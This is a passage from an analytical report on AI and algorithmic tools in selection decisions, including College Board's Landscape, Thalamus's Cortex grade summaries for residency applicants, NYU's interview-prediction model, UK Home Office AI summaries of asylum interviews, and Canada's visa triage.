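On 2 September 2025 the College Board announced that it was discontinuing Landscape, which more than 200 colleges and scholarship organisations were using three years earlier. It cited changes in federal and state policy on how institutions use "demographic and geographic information in admissions". That explanation is vague, but Kanishka Singh reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had been pressing universities to end diversity programmes and threatening their federal funding. Campus Reform's *College Board ends demographic tool used by colleges*, an account by a critic of Landscape, links the decision to a recent White House memo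 on transparency in admissions.

Stepman (2025), in the Daily Signal, welcomed the withdrawal as progress against racial discrimination. In The Philadelphia Citizen, a former university president asked the College Board to bring back Landscape, which she saw as a race-neutral tool that had helped colleges admit more low-income students. Neither side could point to a study showing that Landscape had worked as a racial preference, or one showing how the students it helped had done at college.

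Colleges still get SAT and AP performance data from the College Board. They could also rebuild much of Landscape's neighbourhood data, because incomes, housing and education levels come from a public census survey, and the Opportunity Atlas and Child Opportunity Index are public too. The college attendance data would be harder to replace, since it drew on the College Board's own records. Nobody seems to have published a count of former users that have built or bought a substitute.

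Admissions officers without a dashboard have to go back to looking for context in school profiles, references and essays. Howell and colleagues warn that these sources can favour better-off applicants, because overworked counsellors at poorer schools often can't write a detailed reference for each pupil, and applicants whose parents didn't go to college may get less help with their essays.

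## Grade summaries for medical residency programmes

Landscape showed an applicant's test score beside their schoolmates' scores. Cortex, a review platform for medical training programmes, does something similar with grades. Cortex must first extract the grades from a transcript, though, and in autumn 2025 it extracted some incorrectly.

After medical school, American doctors train in a hospital for several years as residents. Most apply through the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), which the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs. Programmes interview some applicants, and a central algorithm called the Match then assigns places using both sides' preferences. In *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, Roth (2026) explains that the Match dealt with congestion in offers and acceptances, but electronic applications have since moved the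 congestion to an earlier stage, when programmes choose whom to interview.

### A hundred applications per place

According to *Considerations for the equitable selection of thoracic surgery residents and fellows*, for example, the 36 thoracic surgery programmes that take trainees straight from medical school had 54 places in 2025 and a little over 225 applicants, or about four per place. But each applicant applied to roughly 24 programmes, so the average programme received 148 applications for one or two places.

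Programmes in larger specialties receive more applications. One internal medicine programme at New York University had 8,243 applicants over three years, or about 2,750 a year. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership*, Mena Lora, Knodle and colleagues (2026) say that reading an application in full takes 10 to 15 minutes, although their figure is for doctors seeking more specialised training after residency. At that rate, one person would need about 460 to 690 hours to read 2,750 applications. Mena Lora and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 6,400 residency applications, which found that nearly half may not have received holistic review, partly because of the workload.

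Residency programmes used to screen applicants by their scores on Step 1, a national licensing exam, but since 2022 it has reported only pass or fail. Grades from clerkships, the supervised placements in which students learn to look after patients, are an obvious substitute, but medical schools use more than 40 grading scales. *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), by Cortex's maker, Thalamus, reports that an average school gives honours to 30 to 40 per cent of students in a clerkship, while one school gives honours to 5 per cent and another to 99.9 per cent.

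### From transcript to percentile

Thalamus launched Cortex in 2020, and the AAMC made it free to every ERAS programme from July 2025. The AAMC said in its announcement that the platform had cut screening time by half on average, but didn't explain how this was measured.

Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) describes how the grade summary works:

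1. If the transcript file contains text, the software copies it. If the file is a scan, a large language model transcribes the image.
2. A language model picks out the courses and grades and matches them to seven core clerkships, such as surgery, paediatrics and psychiatry. Thalamus staff chose the seven after going through transcripts by hand.
3. The software compares each grade with those of other ERAS applicants from the same school and converts it to a percentile.
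4. If the software can't read a grade reliably, the reviewer sees a "View Transcript" link instead.

The percentile is the midpoint of the group of students who got the same grade:

P = 100 × (b + s/2)

Here b is the share of students with a lower grade and s is the share with the same grade. If 20 per cent fail and 80 per cent pass, a pass counts as 100 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 60. Applied to the range of grading that Thalamus reports, the formula gives these results:

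| Grading at the applicant's school | Applicant's grade | Percentile shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5% get honours | Honours | 97.5 |
| 35% get honours | Honours | 82.5 |
| 99.9% get honours | Honours | About 50 |
| Pass or fail, and everyone passes | Pass | 50 |

This is better than comparing the word "honours" across schools. But the 50s in the last two rows give almost no information about the student, because nearly everyone at the school has the same grade, and a hurried reviewer could easily mistake them for mediocre results. Thalamus adds to this risk by also describing the percentile as the share of students with the same grade or a lower one, which would make the pass in the last row 100.

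The comparison group can be small, too. Cortex shows a grade distribution once it has 10 grades for a clerkship at a school, but where possible it calculates percentiles only among students who took the clerkship in the same term, who may number fewer than 10. If 2 out of 10 students get honours in autumn and 5 out of 10 in spring, an honours grade puts a student at the 90th percentile in autumn and the 75th in spring. Some schools give one grade for several clerkships together, and Cortex repeats it under each, so one bad grade can look like several.

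Applicants from foreign medical schools are more likely to have handwritten, faded or translated transcripts, so their summaries will have more gaps. Reviewers have to do extra work to fill them. Thalamus asks programmes not to penalise applicants for these gaps.

Even a perfect grade summary leaves out teachers' comments. Each school also sends a Medical Student Performance Evaluation (MSPE), a letter that combines grades with comments. *Moving Beyond “Outstanding”*, a 2026 study of neurology programme directors, found that they rely more on such comments as other measures disappear, although schools tend to omit anything negative. Grades are therefore a useful check on the comments, which may in turn explain a bad grade.

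Cortex doesn't combine its percentiles into an overall score, and Thalamus says programmes can't filter, search, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades. But according to the AAMC, Thalamus's AI also reads personal statements and assesses applicants' interest in an academic career.

### Wrong grades in autumn 2025

Programmes could start reviewing that season's applications on 24 September. By 6 October, Thalamus was responding in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) to complaints about wrong grades, and it published a longer account ten days later.

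Thalamus had received 10 reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. Several of the reported grades turned out to be right, so the reports probably contained fewer than 10 confirmed errors. Thalamus also corrected mistakes that it found itself, but it did not say how many.

Thalamus blamed poor scans and pages at odd angles, which it said caused variation in optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into text. It said the cause was not "AI hallucination". That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because Thalamus's own methodology uses a language model to perform the OCR on scans. In the same document, Thalamus warns that the model may misinterpret or fabricate structure when a transcript is ambiguous.

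When someone reported a problem with a grade, Thalamus hid the grade until staff had checked it. The company also ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models to compare the results, and began extracting grades from the MSPE as well. Checking against the MSPE is probably the better safeguard, since all three models can misread the same unclear text. After testing against about 20,000 grades, Thalamus said accuracy was above 99.3 per cent.

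For an applicant with seven grades, an error rate of 0.7 per cent per grade adds up. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 4.8 per cent.

With 2,750 applicants, that is about 130 people. But a bad scan probably causes several errors for the same applicant. If each bad scan spoiled all seven grades, only about 19 people would be affected, but their summaries would be useless. The accuracy figure also dates from after the repairs. Thalamus said accuracy was in line with previous years, but gave no separate figure for the first weeks of the season.

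Thalamus's main reassurance was that in every case it investigated, reviewers had found the correct grade in the official documents, which were always available in Cortex. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a programme could report a wrong grade only after someone had compared it with the original. Thalamus says the same was true of errors it found internally, which is more persuasive, but it doesn't say how many there were or how it knew what each reviewer had looked at.

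The damage was probably limited, because only about a tenth of residency programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October. But Futurism quotes an editorial in the medical journal Laryngoscope describing "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes.

### One wrong grade and a filter

The following case is hypothetical because Cortex doesn't let programmes filter by extracted grades. But it could happen if Cortex added only that feature, or if an office copied the percentiles into a spreadsheet.

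An applicant has honours in surgery from a school where 35 per cent of students get honours, 40 per cent get a high pass and 25 per cent get a pass. The correct percentile is 82.5. The transcript scan is crooked, so the software records a pass and puts the applicant at 12.5. A surgery programme with 1,000 applications reviews only people above the 50th percentile, so nobody there opens the transcript that would correct the mistake. The rejection looks like any other, so neither the programme nor the applicant has any reason to report an error.

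A mistake in an applicant's favour would probably be noticed. If the software turned a pass into honours, the applicant would stay on the list and someone would eventually read the transcript, perhaps before an interview. A filter therefore tends to expose the errors that help applicants but leave the ones that hurt them uncorrected, which also makes the software look more accurate than it is.

A busy reviewer who glances at a 12.5 and moves on to the next applicant can produce much the same result without a filter. Thalamus displays a reminder to verify grades against the transcript, but a programme with time to verify every grade would need the summary less.

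Filters can exclude promising people even when the data is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Residency Recruitment* (Gottlieb-Smith, Xixis and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical applicant who failed a national exam on the first attempt but has done extensive neurology research and excelled in the neurology clerkship. If the programme screens by exam results, reviewers may never see the research.

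### Chad Markey's leaves of absence

In 2026 Wired reported on Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school who suspected that Cortex had damaged his chances. According to Futurism's account of that article, Markey applied to 82 residency programmes for the 2025–26 season. He had good grades, at least 10 published papers and strong references. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of ankylosing spondylitis, an autoimmune disease that once left him unable to walk for six months. His record listed the leaves as "voluntary", although a letter in his application explained the medical reason.

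After a surprising number of rejections, Markey spent months trying to reverse-engineer Cortex. He concluded that it graded applications much lower when they called a leave "voluntary" than when they accurately described the medical circumstances. Thalamus denied using an algorithm to score or rank any applicants that season. Only five of the 82 programmes confirmed to Wired that they weren't using Cortex, so it is unclear how many of the other 77 were.

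The experiments can't establish what happened to Markey's applications, though Futurism treats them as compelling. If he was testing his own imitation of Cortex, he learned how a similar model responds to the word "voluntary", but the real system may not produce such a grade. The account doesn't show what any programme saw on its screen or why it turned him down. A person skimming the file could have reacted badly to three voluntary leaves without using software.

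Markey later emailed programmes directly and got 10 offers, presumably of interviews, since the Match assigns the places. He was due to start in psychiatry at Columbia University in July. The offers suggest that some programmes had overlooked something they valued. Futurism takes them as proof that the software had failed him, but an email also brings an applicant to a particular person's attention and shows unusual interest in the programme. Whether a person or software screened him, "voluntary" was a misleading summary of his history, and a reviewer had to open a letter to find the correction.

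### Twenty overlooked applicants at New York University

Software can also prompt reviewers to reconsider applications they have already rejected. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Decision Support Tool*, Burk-Rafel, Reinstein and colleagues (2021) describe such a tool, which they built at New York University. They used the 8,243 applications from the 2018 to 2020 seasons, 1,235 of which had led to interview invitations. They trained a gradient-boosted model, the same general type as in the college admissions trial, to predict those invitations from more than 60 features of each application.

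The researchers tested the model on the fifth of applicants they had kept out of the training data. It ranked an invited applicant above an uninvited one about 95 per cent of the time, and this fell only to 94 per cent without licensing exam scores. Verghese, Iyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* that the model identified 91 per cent of invited applicants and 85 per cent of the others.

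Out of 1,000 applicants, reviewers would normally invite about 150. At those rates, a programme that used the model as a cut-off would pass about 137 of the 150, along with 128 others, and leave 735 files unread. That would save nearly three-quarters of the reading, but reviewers would never see the files of about 13 applicants they would have invited.

In the 2021 season, the programme's directors instead used the model to reconsider rejections, and chose to interview 20 applicants whom human reviewers had screened out, about 5 per cent of the interviews in a typical year. HealthExec quotes the researchers as calling such applicants "diamonds in the rough". They may have been, but the model copied past decisions, as GRADE did, and the applicant's medical school was an important predictor, which matched the programme's habits. The published results don't show how the 20 did afterwards. The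 researchers also didn't compare this approach with rereading a random batch of rejected files, which might also have turned up some good applicants.

No published study seems to have tested the model on later applicants or at another hospital. It would need such a test now because the application has changed. Step 1 no longer has a numerical score, and ERAS has added a section where applicants can describe hardships they have overcome. Gottlieb-Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained on earlier applications may ignore that section, even at a programme that values resilience.

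Later research has tried to include narrative. Verghese and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a model searched the written material of 185 applicants to a combined internal medicine and paediatrics programme for evidence of the programme's values. The model found 64 per cent of the examples it should have found, and about a third of the examples it flagged were wrong. That might be accurate enough to direct a reader to a passage, but not to replace reading it.

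The AAMC now advises programmes on models of this kind. Its *Use Case 2* warns that past invitations may not reflect applicants' true potential and recommends comparing those invitations with later performance. When a programme invites only 1 to 20 per cent of applicants, a model can look accurate by predicting rejection for nearly everyone, so the guidance suggests penalising missed invitations more heavily in training. It also suggests distinguishing active words such as "lead" from passive ones such as "assist". This seems risky, because a modest applicant may have done the same work as a boastful one. The AAMC expects applicants to learn the keywords and advises checking their claims against other documents.

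### A director who checks every summary

The fellowship programme that Mena Lora and colleagues run at the University of Illinois in Chicago uses a more cautious procedure than Cortex. A language model on the programme's own computers summarises each application, including the personal statement and references, but doesn't rank applicants. The director reads the full application and checks the summary for mistakes and omissions before sharing both with colleagues.

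Reading a summary takes one to two minutes. If a director and four colleagues each spent 12.5 minutes on an application, they would need 62.5 minutes in total. If the colleagues read only the summary, the total falls to about 18.5 minutes, plus the time the director spends checking the summary. Only the colleagues save time, and they save less whenever one of them opens the full application.

Faculty liked the summaries, but the pilot wasn't a controlled test of accuracy or time. It also took place in infectious diseases, a specialty short of applicants, where programmes nationally filled only about 60 per cent of their positions in 2025. Faculty there had time to check every summary, but at New York University's volume, the director's reading alone would take at least 460 hours a year.

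### What applicants can see and correct

In February 2024 the AAMC convened seven experts in data science, organisational psychology and residency selection. They met several times over six months and reviewed standards from other industries before drafting the AAMC's Principles for Responsible AI in Medical School and Residency Selection. As Mena Lora and colleagues summarise the guidance, AI should be human-centred and transparent, and its use should fit an institution's oversight and educational priorities. Their checklist for programme directors also covers whether someone reviews the AI's output before use and whether anyone monitors it for bias. The AAMC promises on its website to be open about the purpose of its AI tools, to test them for bias and to leave decisions to people.

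Before the free national rollout, the AAMC announced that Cortex met its principles. Thalamus has published documentation of its method that is detailed enough for outsiders to find problems. But in autumn 2025 applicants couldn't see the grades Cortex had extracted for them, whereas people have a legal right to inspect their credit reports and dispute mistakes. Thalamus chose not to email applicants about the errors because it didn't want to cause "unnecessary panic", and it advised them not to contact programmes about their transcripts. It later apologised to those who would have liked to hear more.

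Applicants can't easily avoid the software either, because the programme decides how to review their files and most applications go through ERAS. Roth recounts that a doctor called ERAS a monopoly in a 2026 antitrust suit.

Thalamus promised a portal where applicants and medical schools could see how Cortex displayed their data and confirm it, starting with the season that opened in July 2026. It is unclear whether the portal opened on time. Applicants could use it to catch errors that programmes miss, because applicants know their own grades and have good reason to check them. To help someone in Markey's position, the portal would also have to show how Cortex presents a leave of absence and let the applicant correct the label before programmes start reading applications.

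## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Since April 2026, caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, have had AI summaries of the interviews in which asylum seekers explain why they fled. The Home Office doesn't tell asylum seekers about the summaries or let them see one. Thalamus, by contrast, promised residency applicants a portal where they could check what Cortex had extracted from their files.

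An adult who claims asylum has a short screening interview, then a long one about the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the transcript of the long interview can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, has to read the transcript and the other evidence, look up conditions in the person's country and decide the claim. Anyone refused can usually appeal to a tribunal.

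The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the interview transcript into a short summary. It doesn't score the claim or recommend an outcome. A companion tool searches and summarises country information. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model. The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt that tells the model what to write.

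In one way, asylum suits a summary tool better than college admissions does, because nobody has to rank the applicants. But if a caseworker misses a fact, the Home Office may send someone back to the people they fled from.

### Why small details matter

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for Open Rights Group in February 2026, sets out the test for asylum claims. The caseworker first decides whether the applicant more likely than not has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and really fears persecution. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if the applicant goes back.

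People who flee often bring few documents, so their claims depend heavily on whether their account is consistent with itself and with reports about their country. In a judgment from 2000 that the opinion quotes, Lord Justice Sedley wrote that everything that could bear on the claim must get the weight it is due, "great or little", but a decision-maker who relies on a summary may give no weight to a fact it leaves out.

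Suppose a man says on page 6 of his transcript that soldiers arrested him in March, and on page 31 that it was April. On page 33 he explains that he uses a different calendar and the interpreter converted the date wrongly. A summary that gives both dates without the explanation makes him look unreliable. If it gives only the first date, it leaves out a discrepancy that the caseworker ought to consider. "He was arrested in the spring" would be accurate, but it would leave out both the discrepancy and the explanation.

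A summary can also soften an account. "They hung me by my wrists from a pipe" might become "he reports mistreatment in custody". This is true, but it omits the pipe, a detail that a caseworker could compare with other reports from the same prison. Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, distinguishes between a tool that retrieves testimony and a language model, which reconstructs it as new and more schematic prose. A caseworker who reads only the new version can't judge how the person told the story.

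### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two decision-making units in 2024, for eight weeks from May and another eight from September. The test group, which had the summaries, included 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second. The comparison group, which didn't, had 15 in each phase. The test group logged 334 cases and the comparison group 95. The test group spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

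Technical specialists reviewed every summary before any caseworker used it. They removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or leaving out information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The designers kept the pilot simple by leaving out references to where in the transcript each fact came from, and some caseworkers said that without these references they saved very little time.

After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered a survey. The evaluation gives only percentages, but these are easy to convert into numbers of people.

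| Survey answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would carry on using the tool | 65% | 17 |
| They were not fully confident in the summary | 23% | 6 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |

The 23 per cent figure has since become one of the best known about the tool. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible, gave it without the size of the survey, and the Open Rights Group's October report describes it as 23 per cent of caseworkers. The figure represents six people, and 34 of their colleagues didn't reply. The Home Office left out the answers to the survey after the second phase because only six people responded. The 23 per cent result is poor evidence of whether caseworkers trust the tool.

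### How far to trust the pilot

The caseworkers recorded their own times and knew whether they had the new tool. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and it doesn't report assigning caseworkers or cases at random. Each caseworker logged only about three cases per phase, so a few slow readers or unusually long transcripts among the 95 comparison cases could have moved the average. For the policy search tool, the Home Office checked that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. It reports no such check for the summaries and gives no margin of error for the 23 minutes.

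A bigger problem is that caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that specialists had already approved, so the pilot can't show what happens when a bad one reaches them. The 23-minute saving also leaves out the specialists' time. If a specialist needed 23 minutes to check a summary against a long transcript, the department saved no time overall.

The Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse. Reviewers had checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion, but the evaluation doesn't give the size of the sample. (The legal opinion takes this as a comparison of how claims turned out. That seems to be a misreading, because the evaluation also mentions reviewers' reasons for not sustaining a decision.)

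Even a large sample might not have helped much, because so many asylum decisions contain errors. *Regular procedure*, a guide to the British asylum system, cites a National Audit Office report that found "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025. At that rate, reviewing all 429 cases in the pilot would have measured the difference in error rates between the groups only to within about 11 percentage points. If the tool had caused serious errors in an additional one in ten decisions, the pilot might well have missed it.

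That error rate also means that unaided reading is not a reliable benchmark. A caseworker on page 45 of a transcript at the end of the day will miss things too, and the legal opinion accepts that reducing caseworkers' workload could improve decisions. Good summaries may well prevent more errors than they cause, but the pilot was too small to tell.

The Home Office also interviewed 11 caseworkers, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This isn't very reassuring, because people in the product-review experiment described earlier underestimated how much AI summaries had affected them.

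### If caseworkers still read everything

Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the Home Office still requires caseworkers to read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister who chairs a cross-party group on refugees, agrees that they should. He said in Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents".

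It is unclear how reading a summary as well as the whole transcript could save a caseworker 23 minutes. In their legal opinion, the barristers find it hard to see how the tool could save any time if caseworkers had to check each summary against the full transcript. They suspect that there is no such requirement and that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent. Illingworth argues more bluntly that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

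Caseworkers could have saved 23 minutes and still read every page of the transcript. A caseworker may read a transcript once, leave the case for a while and then have to read it again before writing the decision. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so it may have replaced the second reading. People may also read faster when they know roughly what is coming. The legal opinion gives these possibilities too little weight. But nobody measured how much of the transcript people read, so the pilot doesn't show whether caseworkers skipped the first reading or only saved time on the second. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long.

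Properly checking a summary would soon use up the 23 minutes it saves. Without references, a caseworker who wants to confirm a statement has to search 50 pages for it. Ten searches of a little over two minutes each would take that long, and they would catch only mistakes in what the summary includes. The caseworker has to read the transcript to find what was left out.

The barristers suggest an index instead. Software could label the transcript to show, for example, that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 deal with torture, and the caseworker would then read the applicant's own words. An index can't soften or reword the testimony, but like a summary it can miss a passage, so the caseworker would still need to read the rest. It would probably also save less time than a summary. Adding references to the summaries would be a smaller change, and according to the evaluation, the Home Office could reconsider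 its choice to leave them out.

Mistakes are expensive for the government too. The legal opinion cites a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30 (an invented figure), the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50, and one extra appeal would cancel the saving from about 350 cases.

### What language models leave out

The legal opinion collects research on how summaries go wrong. Language models can concentrate on the beginning and end of a long text and lose information from the middle. They have trouble with ambiguous words and with what a speaker implies but doesn't say. They also tend to be less accurate about cultures that English texts rarely discuss.

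All of these mistakes could matter in an asylum interview. An applicant may mention a rape only indirectly, hours into the conversation and through an interpreter, and that passage may fall in the middle of the transcript. But the research the barristers cite used other kinds of text, such as short stories, so it identifies mistakes to test for but doesn't measure how often the Home Office's tool makes them. Much of the research also dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, though GPT-4o itself came out that year.

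The closest evidence comes from social care, where councils use similar tools to summarise case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the records of 617 people receiving care in London, swapped the sex in each record and had language models summarise both versions. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and understated women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that relied on Gemma's summaries could therefore give a woman less help than a man with identical needs, even if every sentence in her summary were true.

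Because the two models differed, the Home Office can't assume that its own model is biased, or that it isn't. It could run the same test on old transcripts by changing the applicant's sex or nationality and comparing the summaries. The pilot examined only decisions, and found no significant difference in outcomes between the test and comparison groups for the most common nationality. According to the evaluation, the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

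### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office had planned to introduce the tool in January 2026. On 28 April, Norris told Parliament in one answer that it had gone live the day before, and in another that it was not yet operational.

Specialists no longer check every summary. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 between April and July. According to Illingworth, 139 of these passed and 45, or 22 per cent, failed. Summaries that fail or raise a query get a second review. Of the 56 that had one, 30 failed it, which is 15 per cent of the 203. The final failure rate could be a little higher, because 64 summaries didn't pass the first time and only 56 seem to have had a second review.

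If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between 10 and 20 per cent by the second review's standard, and between 16 and 28 per cent by the first's. Both ranges are above the pilot's 9 per cent, but the comparison isn't exact because the Home Office has changed the test. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Illingworth found in a freedom of information reply that a summary now fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency.

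The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score alone doesn't fail a summary. A specialist might still fail such a summary as useless. The rule is still strange, because the tool's omissions are harder to notice than its mistakes. A summary could leave out the explanation on page 33 and pass, because everything in it would be consistent with the transcript.

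The Open Rights Group says the specialists checked 0.3 per cent of summaries, which is probably too low. The group assumes that the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the number of cases the Home Office handles each month. But only 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025, and the queue has shrunk since then. If the tool produced 10,000 summaries, for example, the specialists checked 2 per cent. A random sample of 203 is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, whatever share of the total it is, but it doesn't protect the people whose summaries weren't checked. If 15 per cent of 10,000 summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received about 1,500 of them, and the specialists would have caught about 30.

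Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. With a failure rate of 15 per cent, most bad summaries probably went unreported, though caseworkers may have noticed some of the errors. The wrong grades in Cortex were also discovered only when someone compared them with the original.

It is also unclear whether the tool has made decisions faster. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Open Rights Group found the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer first decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. These figures do not prove that the summaries slowed caseworkers down, since a shorter queue left fewer cases to decide and staffing may also have changed. But they do not support the claim of a large time saving. Norris said in April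 that the department planned further evaluations, and a spokesperson has since promised to publish them.

### Seeing and correcting a summary

Asylum seekers or their lawyers can get the transcript and recording of the interview, but not the summary. In April Norris told Parliament that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI hadn't changed this. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris in July, confirmed in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants about AI.

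The barristers think this is probably unlawful. They argue that fairness entitles asylum seekers to know that the Home Office uses AI in the process and how it does so, and to receive the summary. The argument is strongest for interview summaries, because the applicant provided the information and is well placed to correct it. They add that data protection law may require accurate summaries and a chance to correct them. However, they see no legal problem if a caseworker uses the summary as an aid and still properly considers the entire transcript.

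The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, commissioned this opinion, so it presents one side's case, and no court appears to have ruled on it. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Home Office said it sees no need to tell claimants about the tool, because the tool doesn't replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript. That argument is reasonable only if caseworkers do read the whole transcript, since the summary is then like a caseworker's notes, which a claimant has little reason to correct. The Home Office hasn't published anything to show that caseworkers read the whole transcript.

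Showing applicants the summary would catch omissions that the specialists' checks miss, because only the applicant both knows what the interview covered and has every reason to look for what is missing. But the summary is in English, so many applicants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to read it, which would add expense, and a round of corrections would delay the decision. Sending the summary to the applicant's lawyer with the transcript would be cheaper, though it wouldn't help applicants who have no lawyer.

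Telling applicants that a summary was used would also matter after a refusal. A refusal letter may reveal a mistake, for example by stating that the applicant never mentioned an arrest that appears on page 6. But a lawyer who doesn't know that the caseworker had a summary can't ask whether the mistake came from it, and the Home Office would be less likely to learn of a fault that affected other people.

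MPs also asked about the Home Office's own safeguards. Norris said that it had completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots, and planned to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in use. By October the Open Rights Group had obtained only redacted versions of the data protection assessments. When asked whether the department had used the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for public bodies, Norris replied that the pilots predated it. They did, but the Playbook came out in February 2025, more than a year before the rollout. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) treats this reply as confirmation that the Home Office didn't follow the Playbook. This goes too far, because Norris also said that the department follows government guidance for all AI development.

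The Playbook requires departments to list such tools in a public register. The Home Office has not listed this one, and says it is completing its records retrospectively. Illingworth notes that other public bodies, including the courts service and the schools inspectorate, have registered their own summarising tools.

### Outside scrutiny

Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that by late October the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but wouldn't say whether it was considering inspecting the tools. The previous year, the inspector had found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of them varied. The Information Commission, which regulates data protection, was investigating the Home Office's refusal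 to say how staff use the tools and what training they get.

In July a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. Nothing published links that document to the summary tool, which works from interview transcripts. But the case shows that invented material can end up in a refusal without a caseworker catching it.

OpenAI told Wired that it would retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to switch to another model within weeks. A newer model may well write better summaries, but the Home Office would have to measure its error rate, because the pilot and the 203 checks covered only the old one.

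## Canada's visa office: a summary spreadsheet and automatic approval

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses Chinook, a Microsoft Excel program that arranges facts about many applicants in columns. It is a much plainer summary tool than the Home Office's. For visitor visas, IRCC also uses triage models that approve part of some applications before any officer opens them.

News reports have often confused Chinook with the triage models. Chinook uses no AI and leaves every decision to the officer. The triage models use machine learning and make decisions, but only in the applicant's favour.

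The department piloted Chinook in 2018 and launched it in 2019. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that Chinook copies information from the department's main database, which can be slow and spreads each application over several screens. Officers may use Chinook for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. They can enter risk indicators, which warn colleagues about a trend or concern, and keywords, which can also pick out urgent cases such as weddings. Meurrens's *Chinook*, an immigration lawyer's summary of a government affidavit, says that officers see several applications on one sheet and complete administrative steps in batches. A refusal notes generator supplies ready-made reasons that officers can edit.

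The triage models began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department extended them to all other countries in January 2022. A visitor has to pass two tests. Eligibility covers the requirements for the visa, including whether the person will leave Canada on time, and admissibility covers matters such as security and crime. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes the process, based partly on interviews with officials:

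1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out applications with complications, such as a possible criminal record or a child travelling alone. These go straight to an officer.
2. A model sorts the rest into three tiers by complexity.
3. The software approves the eligibility of everyone in Tier 1. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3.
4. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision.

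The model is a decision tree. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes how the software searched past applications for combinations of characteristics that consistently led to the same outcome, and turned them into rules. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the method and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

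### Where a person first reads the documents

Two hypothetical applicants want visas to visit Canada. A retired teacher in Delhi visited a son in Toronto four years ago and wants to go again. A self-employed carpenter in Lagos has never been abroad and wants to spend six weeks with a sister who is recovering from surgery. The carpenter attaches a letter from the sister's hospital and explains that the bank balance is low because the savings are invested in the workshop.

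| Stage | Teacher | Carpenter |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' rules | No complications | No complications |
| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 or 3 |
| Eligibility | Software approves it | An officer decides, perhaps using Chinook |
| Admissibility and final decision | An officer | An officer |

The officer who checks admissibility is normally the first person to open the teacher's file. That officer can overturn the eligibility approval but has little reason to study the bank statements. It's possible that nobody ever reads them, though this doesn't harm the teacher.

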